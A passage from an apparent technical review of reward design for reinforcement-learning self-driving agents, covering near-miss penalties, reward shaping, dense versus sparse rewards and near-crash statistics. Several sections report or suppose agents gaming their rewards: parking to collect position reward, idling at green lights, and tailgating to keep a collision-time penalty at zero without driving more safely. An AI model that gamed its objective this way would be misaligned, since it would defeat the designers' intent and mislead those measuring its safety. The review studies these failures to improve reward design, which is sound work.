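| Cross safely | 4 | −0.2 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 2 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

If q is the probability of a crash, crossing is worth the same as staying put when

q × (−10.1) + (1 − q) × 0.8 = −1

This gives q = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 16.5%. The reward therefore favours crossing even if the car crashes on one attempt in seven. Discounting at 0.99 per step, which this calculation omits, would lower the figure only to about 13%.

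A 16.5% collision risk on a crossing of about 20 m amounts to one collision every 110 m. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards, from a study of driving through crowds, allowed about one collision per kilometre. That rate is 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Isele and colleagues would have needed a penalty of about 18,000 points instead of 10 to lower the accepted risk to one crash in 10,000 crossings. With a penalty that large, an untrained agent would crash so often that it would correctly learn not to drive, and would then stop practising. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or openly using reward shaping to get through the early stage.

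### Is a near-miss penalty shaping?

Their main objection to shaping is that it rewards the behaviour designers expect to work rather than the outcome they want. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Shaping can also speed up learning but lower the quality of the best driving the agent can reach, and researchers who look mainly at learning speed may not notice.

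Eight of the ten studies that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used shaping. None of them separated the shaping terms from the true objective or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only three reported their trained agents' total reward. For the others, it is hard to tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from the reward itself.

Knox and colleagues classify rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, so a near-miss penalty would normally count as shaping too. But part of the penalty may measure a real outcome. They point out that late braking can frighten passengers even when the car is in no danger, and they think a complete reward should include the passengers' experience.

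As in the earlier junction example, near-miss penalties on safe crossings can make staying put the better choice. Here, this happens once the penalties total more than 1.8 points. A crash penalty can't do this, however large, because a crossing with no chance of a crash is still worth 0.8 points.

### How often researchers penalise near-misses

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues cite three studies with a safety term based on TTC, three with one based on distance, and four that penalise near-collisions. They recommend combining a dense term, such as TTC or headway, with a sparse penalty for collisions. A dense reward gives the agent feedback at most steps, and a sparse one only at rare events such as a crash or an arrival. The dense term they recommend is shaping by the 2021 paper's definition.

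Near-miss penalties are even rarer in the roughly 100 CARLA studies covered by Delavari and colleagues' 2025 review. Around 70 of the studies penalised collisions, but only two penalised a low time to collision (TTC). A third study penalised near-misses, defined as pedestrians entering a safety buffer around the car.

Other dense rewards are common. About 60 of the studies had a term for speed, and nearly 40 penalised the car for drifting from its lane or planned path. Most of the evidence on how dense rewards distort driving therefore concerns speed and position, and applies to near-miss penalties only by analogy.

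### What dense rewards contribute early in training

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, compared dense and sparse rewards on two CARLA tasks: following a lane on empty roads, and overtaking a single slower car and returning to the lane. The sparse reward was 1 for a successful drive and 0 otherwise. The dense reward combined progress, speed and lane discipline with penalties for stalling and collisions. The paper names TTC as one source of the dense reward, but its detailed list of terms doesn't include it.

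Their main method uses both rewards:

1. A teacher agent learns a world model and a policy from the dense reward.
2. The researchers freeze the teacher.
3. A student agent learns a new policy from the sparse reward alone. Meanwhile, an extra training term pushes its world model to represent each scene, and predict what follows, as the teacher's does.

This is a form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another has learned. The student never copies the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward. The table shows the percentage of successful drives, averaged over three random seeds:

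| Agent | Lane following, familiar routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, familiar routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (dense reward) | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward only | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sparse reward with hindsight replay | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Student (sparse reward, teacher's world model) | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

With only the sparse reward, the agent learned neither task, probably because it almost never succeeded by chance. Hindsight replay relabels a failed drive as a successful attempt to reach wherever the car ended up. This was enough for the agent to learn lane following but not overtaking. The dense reward let the agent start learning both tasks.

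Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, also found that dense rewards helped at first, this time in city traffic. They took the reward of an earlier agent called Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading, and compared it with a simpler one based on how much of the route the car completes. They measured each agent's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction. The batch size is the number of recorded steps behind each adjustment of the network:

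| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's dense reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the dense reward produced better driving and varied less between training runs. With larger batches, the dense reward failed almost completely, while the simple reward produced the best of the four results.

Larger batches make it practical to train on far more driving, because many simulators can run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data for a modified version of their agent from 10 million steps to 300 million, with batches of 16,384. Its driving score rose from 31 to 64. They didn't report training with Roach's reward at that scale, so that reward's failure is documented only for the smaller increase in batch size, from 256 to 1,024.

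### Stopping and crawling

The Roach agent that scored 2 had learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car in the right place and pointing the right way earns good position and heading rewards, and misses out only on the speed reward. By the end of training, the agent had started to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape such a habit. Too few updates may be a simpler explanation. If the total amount of driving stayed the same, the larger batches left the agent with only a quarter as many updates, so it might have recovered with longer training. However, the simple reward did better with equally few updates.

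Some Roach agents also learned to wait at green lights. At a red light, the speed reward is highest when the car is stationary, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time. An agent that waited through the short green phase could keep collecting this reward without risking a collision. Many agents eventually stopped doing this, but one fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up after passing it.

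Researchers observed the stalling directly in these cases, but rewards for speed and position caused it. The case that danger penalties also cause stalling is partly theoretical. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier study whose reward consisted only of penalties for colliding and leaving the road. If other traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. They argue that the agent learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers, and because the other cars followed recorded paths and would have hit a parked car.

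There is also indirect evidence that stalling is common. Eleven of the studies reviewed by Delavari and colleagues end a drive if the car stays still for too long. Some researchers may do this just to save simulation time, but the rule also protects against an agent that learns to wait.

### Refusing safe gaps

A near-miss penalty seems especially likely to make a car refuse safe gaps in traffic, as in the earlier junction example. So far this is only an argument. To test it, researchers would have to record every gap long enough for a safe crossing or merge, and count how many the car took. None of the common evaluation measures that Delavari and colleagues list does this. A refused gap shows up only indirectly, as a longer journey or a drive that runs out of time.

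The closest evidence comes from the roundabout experiment with Safety Potential, where a penalty based on distance left more drives unfinished than one based on time to collision (TTC). This could be explained by the car refusing gaps in traffic or by it driving slowly in general.

Jaeger and colleagues observed the opposite problem, in which the car takes gaps it should refuse. Roach's training ends a drive if the car strays 3.5 m from a lane chosen by a route planner, so the agent has to change lanes at fixed points regardless of traffic. It should have stopped and waited when a car was coming, but it often failed to and crashed.

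### Trading one fault for another

There is better evidence that a reward term can improve one measure of driving while making another worse. The worst-case risk term in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, for example, reduced collisions but made the car leave the road more often.

In Khanzada and Kwon's overtaking experiment, the teacher reached the goal without a crash in 95% of drives on familiar routes but completed the overtake in only 71%. Its dense reward included points for progress and speed, so it could earn a fairly high reward without finishing the manoeuvre. The student, rewarded only for a successful overtake, completed the manoeuvre 93% of the time.

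However, the student had 6.1 collisions per kilometre on those routes, compared with the teacher's 2.9. The teacher lost 500 points for every collision, while the student only missed out on its reward, so removing the dense safety penalty may have made the driving less safe. In lane following, the student had fewer collisions than the teacher, 0.4 per kilometre compared with 2.6, but those roads had no other traffic.

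A sparse reward can also lead to a trade-off between reaching the goal and staying in lane. On familiar lane-following routes, the agent with hindsight replay succeeded almost as often as the teacher, but it crossed lane markings 159 times per kilometre, against the teacher's 26. The agent's reward depended only on reaching the goal without a collision.

Other trade-offs are plausible but unmeasured. For example, Abouelazm and colleagues note that two studies penalise hard braking to improve comfort, which could conflict with safety when the car must make an emergency stop.

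### Overfitting to the shaped reward

Khanzada and Kwon argue that an agent trained on a dense reward learns to exploit the reward's quirks and fails when conditions change. The overtaking results seem to support this, since the teacher's success rate fell from 95% on familiar routes to 0.2% on new ones. The student succeeded about 27 times as often as the teacher on the new routes.

Although 6.2% is 27 times the comparison figure, it is still low. The student's success rate also fell by 87 points, even though its policy had never received the dense reward. In lane following, it fell by 43 points, compared with 29 for the teacher. Both agents seem to have overfitted mainly to the training routes, and more varied routes might help more than a different reward.

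The student also benefited from a teacher that had already completed a full training run. A fairer test would give the dense agent as much training as the teacher and student had combined. The results are good evidence that the student drove better than the teacher, but weak evidence that overfitting to the dense reward was the reason.

The racing study that Knox and colleagues examined is a clearer case. The reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, and the study's researchers gave this as one reason it didn't take the best line through the course.

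Roach's reward worked with its original training settings but failed when Jaeger and colleagues increased the batch size, which fits the concern about trial and error. A near-miss penalty tuned on a small training run might have the same problem.

### Putting the terms on a common scale

One proposed remedy is to normalise the reward, so that no term dominates just because of its units. The designer also has to compare totals over a whole drive, because limiting the size of each term at a single step isn't enough. In a 2020 CARLA study, Toromanoff and colleagues kept the reward between −1 and 1 at each step and took off 1 point for a crash. A car that drives well can earn 1 point ten times a second, or 1,200 points over a 1 km route at 30 km/h. Knox and colleagues calculate that a car that crashes halfway scores 599, while one that never moves scores 25 before the drive ends.

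Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Near-misses have no such official value. If one near-miss in a million led to a death, and nothing else mattered, the right penalty would be $11.60. To set the penalty this way, the designer would need to know how often near-misses lead to serious crashes.

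### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Jaeger and colleagues change how the reward combines its terms:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Each factor is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it breaks the rule. A collision ends the drive, with a final penalty of 1 point.

Suppose the car completes 0.1% of its route in one step during a near-miss. Multiplying the reward by 0.5 gives it 0.05 points instead of 0.1. Standing still earns nothing, so driving on is better. If the designer subtracted a penalty of 0.2, the same step would score −0.1, and standing still would be better. Multiplying the reward still gives the agent a reason to avoid near-misses, because it can earn points for each stretch of the route only once.

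CaRL includes a TTC penalty, apparently as one of these factors. But the comparison with Roach changed the whole reward at once, so it doesn't show what this penalty contributed.

This reward fails the second check of Knox and colleagues because it ranks a crash halfway along the route above staying parked. The car that crashes keeps 49 of the 100 available points, while the parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty small so that it doesn't discourage a policy early in training from setting off. CARLA's driving score ranks the two outcomes the same way, so the reward matches the benchmark but not most people's view of safe driving. A crash near the destination loses especially few points because little of the route remains.

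Jaeger and colleagues also had to change the simple reward for another simulator, nuPlan, where each drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing the route, the agent had no more reward to lose by crashing, so they added a small bonus for every step.

They also warn that the simple reward may be harder to learn with Q-learning than with the method they used, PPO, which draws on rewards from a longer stretch of driving. Dense penalties may therefore be more useful in systems like those in the Ford highway studies.

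### Fading and distillation

Another option is to fade the near-miss penalty out during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do with advice. At the junction, this would work only if the agent was still exploring once the penalty became small enough. Knox and colleagues propose the reverse for collisions, a penalty that starts small and grows to full size as the agent improves, but they didn't test it.

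With distillation, the final policy's objective never includes the dense reward. Khanzada and Kwon's results are encouraging, but the method proved fragile. When they combined it with hindsight replay, success on new lane-following routes fell from 49.5% to 1.7%.

They also didn't test it with a near-miss penalty. A teacher trained with one might pass on a world model that represents dangerous situations well, without passing on the teacher's tendency to avoid them. But the student's reward would then not encourage it to keep more distance than it needs to avoid a crash. If the designer wants a safety margin for its own sake, the student's reward must still include some penalty for near-misses.

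Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true reward and the shaped reward separately, which is simpler and can be done with any of these methods. If a near-miss penalty made the agent too cautious, its shaped reward could keep rising during training while its true reward stalled or fell.

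## Whether fewer near-misses mean fewer collisions on real roads

To set a near-miss penalty in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, an engineer has to know how many near-misses occur for every crash. Traffic researchers have studied this ratio for decades because they, like the learning agent, see too few crashes to learn much from them.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two conditions for using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes. Both must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together. Their counterexample is a workplace where a machine injures people's hands and objects sometimes fall from the roof and kill someone. Hand injuries are more common than deaths, but making the machine safer would not prevent the deaths.

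### What the 100-Car study recorded

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to cars that people use every day. The 100-Car study did this around Washington, D.C., for about a year, with 241 drivers. It recorded 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes. A near-crash was any situation that required a sudden evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. A crash was any contact with measurable force, including a tyre striking a kerb. The police had reports of only 12 of the 69 crashes, so the study provides little evidence about serious crashes.

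Sensors first picked out moments of hard braking, sharp swerving or low TTC, and staff then watched the videos. They viewed more than 110,000 moments and confirmed about 10,500 as safety-related, most of them milder than a near-crash. The researchers had set loose thresholds to miss very little. Even so, predictive penalties may also punish many harmless moments, because they usually rely on a formula and nobody checks the video.

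Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency for that driver. At that rate, a driver with five more near-crashes than another would have nearly three times as many crashes. The study compared different drivers, so it doesn't prove that preventing a driver's near-crashes would prevent crashes. A driver who is often drowsy, for example, will probably have more of both.

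The two counts also rose together across lighting, weather and road surfaces, with R-squared values of at least 0.97, where 1 means a perfect straight-line fit. These values are weaker evidence than they appear, because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions and both counts would be highest there even if the link were weak.

The researchers found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. The clearest difference was in how drivers reacted. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, the driver took evasive action in all 377 near-crashes with a recorded response, but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre. But the difference still means that penalising hard braking alone would be a mistake, because an agent could avoid the penalty by not braking.

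### Some near-misses are much closer to crashes than others

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varied widely with the type of conflict:

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| No other road user (single vehicle) | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
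| All types, including others | 69 | 761 | 11 |

If the penalty reflected the chance of a crash, it would be about 13 times as large for a single-vehicle near-crash as for one with a vehicle ahead. That ratio ignores severity, and 18 of the 24 single-vehicle crashes were only minor contacts or tyre strikes. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, there were 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads but only about 7 on wet, icy or otherwise poor surfaces, so a penalty that ignores the road surface would be too small on poor ones.

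The definition of a near-miss makes an even larger difference. Guo and colleagues cite simulation studies with about 20,000 traffic conflicts per real crash, compared with 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car study. The definitions of a crash probably differ too, but an engineer who confused the two ratios could set the penalty wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

Adding near-crashes to crash data also makes known dangers look smaller. The odds of a driver being drowsy were 7.12 times as high in crashes as in normal driving. Including near-crashes lowered this odds ratio to 4.32. The ratio for poor road surfaces fell from 3.11 to 1.56. The larger sample made the estimates more precise, and those for all five factors tested fell, so Guo and colleagues recommend treating the combined estimates as lower limits. An agent that learned only from near-misses could likewise underestimate the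 danger of an icy road.

In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence (2026) had people rate the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger naturalistic study. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that using them as a stand-in for the most extreme crashes needs more work.

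### Estimating crashes from the closest calls

Extreme value theory avoids the need for a fixed ratio. This branch of statistics uses the most extreme observations to estimate how often even more extreme events will happen. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, gives the example of designing a sea wall to last 100 years from only ten years of sea-level data. In traffic, the method uses near-misses to estimate how often crashes will happen. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that it needs no crash records.

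Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, applied it to right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They measured post-encroachment time (PET), the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Film an intersection for eight hours and divide the recording into 32 blocks of 15 minutes.
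2. Find the shortest PET in each block and reverse its sign, so that 3 s becomes −3 and a crash is zero or above.
3. Fit an extreme value distribution to these numbers.
4. Read off the probability of zero or above, and multiply it by the number of blocks in the period of interest.

For the simplest such distribution, the probability of a crash in one block is

crash probability = 1 − exp(−exp(μ / σ))

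where μ is the distribution's peak and σ its spread. Suppose the peak is at −4 s and the spread is 0.4 s. The probability is then about 0.000045 per block. A year has about 17,650 daytime blocks, which gives 0.8 crashes a year. (Songchitruksa and Tarko's text gives this number of blocks for four years, but four years would have about 70,600.)

If the spread is 0.5 s instead, the estimate rises to 5.9 crashes a year. With only 32 blocks, an error of a tenth of a second in the spread is quite plausible, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of seven. Songchitruksa and Tarko similarly found that their estimates had a large variance when they compared them with four years of recorded crashes, though they call the relationship promising. Their simulations suggest that a few weeks of observation would give about the same precision as three years of crash counts.

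Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested the approach on cars in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, using 250,000 km of human driving. They found the estimated frequency of rear-end collisions "reasonable" compared with crash statistics, but the estimate depended on how they fitted the distribution. When they used only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. They attribute this to the drivers being trained test drivers. That may be right, but such an explanation also makes it hard to tell when the method has failed.

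Extrapolation also worked better with a measure of how close the car was to an unavoidable collision than with one of how close it was to contact. One measure of the first kind is the ratio of braking needed to braking available, which passes 1 when braking can no longer prevent the crash. In the highway scene, this happens while the time to collision (TTC) is still 1.25 s. That favours basing penalties on the braking needed rather than on TTC, at least for a car following another.

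The method has also exposed problems in the naturalistic data. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used it to check whether the way the 100-Car researchers selected near-crashes had introduced bias. Two separate tests found a severe discrepancy involving rear-striking near-crashes. These near-crashes most resemble the highway scene, and conflicts with a vehicle ahead made up half of all near-crashes in the study.

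### What TTC and post-encroachment time each miss

The review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, concludes that no single measure suits every encounter. PET suits crossing paths, where ordinary TTC can be undefined or misleading, but it has blind spots of its own:

| Encounter | TTC | PET |
|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a junction and clears the ego vehicle's path 0.3 s before the ego vehicle arrives | Infinite, because they would not touch | 0.3 s |
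| A driver stops 1 m short of a pedestrian who has frozen in the road, then waits 7 s after the pedestrian leaves | Falls to about 0.5 s | More than 7 s |
| Two cars travelling at 25 m/s in opposite directions pass half a metre apart | 1 s or infinite, depending on the version | None, because their paths never cross |

The first encounter is a near-miss that TTC does not detect. In the second, the driver makes an emergency stop, braking from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s², but the PET is above 6 s, the loosest threshold in the review.

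Both measures work badly for the third encounter. A TTC based only on distance along the road falls to 1 s when the cars are 50 m apart, and would do so whenever two cars passed on a country road. A TTC that also includes their sideways positions is infinite as long as both drive straight, even though the half-metre gap would close if one car steered just over one degree towards the other for the last second. A minimum sideways clearance would identify this encounter better than either measure.

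PET also has a drawback as a predictive penalty, because its value is known only once the second road user reaches the spot the first has left. A simulator could apply the penalty then, but the agent would have to learn which earlier action led to it. To penalise the action immediately, the predictor has to estimate PET from the road users' current positions and speeds, which requires the same kind of motion forecast as TTC.

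### Evidence from automated vehicles

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Over an earlier 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. These are strong safety results, but they count only claims, so we can't tell from them whether near-misses predict claims.

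Other researchers estimate crash risk from near-misses that automated vehicles' sensors record. Salah and colleagues describe one such study, which used extreme value models on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to near-misses with kerbs and barriers. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses the braking-needed measure on field data from Volvo cars to predict how likely collisions are. These estimates appeal to developers because they are available before anyone has crashed. But to validate them for an automated driver, researchers would have to compare that driver's near-misses with its later crashes.

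Ratios from human drivers may not apply to automated vehicles, which have different kinds of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. For driverless vehicles, the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

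In the 100-Car study, 39 of the 69 crashes were single-vehicle crashes or collisions with the vehicle ahead. A developer who used that study to estimate an automated car's crashes from its near-misses would be relying mainly on crash types that such cars seldom have. A penalty based on the gap ahead also does little to prevent the car from being hit from behind, and could make that more likely if it taught the car to brake abruptly. Jang considers whether abrupt braking causes automated cars to be hit more often, but finds no sign of this in how they were moving at impact.

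### What training could do to the relationship

Unlike the human drivers in these studies, a learning agent is trying to lower a near-miss score, and it will use whatever method loses the least reward. If it leaves longer gaps and slows down earlier, it removes a cause that near-misses share with crashes, and both should fall. But it may instead remove the near-misses that are easiest to avoid, which may not reduce crashes.

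The 100-Car counts show how a fall in near-crashes could overstate the fall in crashes. If training removed every conflict with a vehicle ahead and nothing else changed, near-crashes would halve, from 761 to 381, but crashes would fall by only about a fifth, from 69 to 54. Applying the original ratio of crashes to near-crashes would give 35 crashes.

An agent could also lower the measure without becoming safer. With a penalty on TTC alone, it could tailgate at the same speed as the car ahead, which keeps the TTC infinite. If it learned to keep its TTC just above the penalty threshold, the closest calls would nearly vanish from the data, and an extreme value distribution fitted to the data would make crashes look almost impossible.

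That could be badly wrong if the remaining crashes have another cause, such as a failure to see something. Åsljung mentions a camera system that fails to recognise a type of object missing from its training data. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian can't calculate a TTC for them, so it receives no penalty and its own log contains no near-miss. Roadside sensors like those Salah and colleagues review could still record the encounter.

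None of these studies trained an agent to avoid near-misses and then checked whether the remaining ones still predicted its crashes. The roundabout experiment with Safety Potential showed that a penalty on time-to-collision (TTC) can reduce collisions in a simulator, but a lower collision rate doesn't show whether the ratio of near-misses to collisions stayed the same.

Researchers could test whether fewer near-misses mean fewer collisions in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one. They could train several agents with TTC penalties of different sizes, then count crashes, near-misses based on TTC, and near-misses based on the braking needed, which was never penalised. If TTC near-misses fell much faster than crashes and braking near-misses as the penalty increased, the agents would have learned to avoid low TTC values more than to avoid danger.
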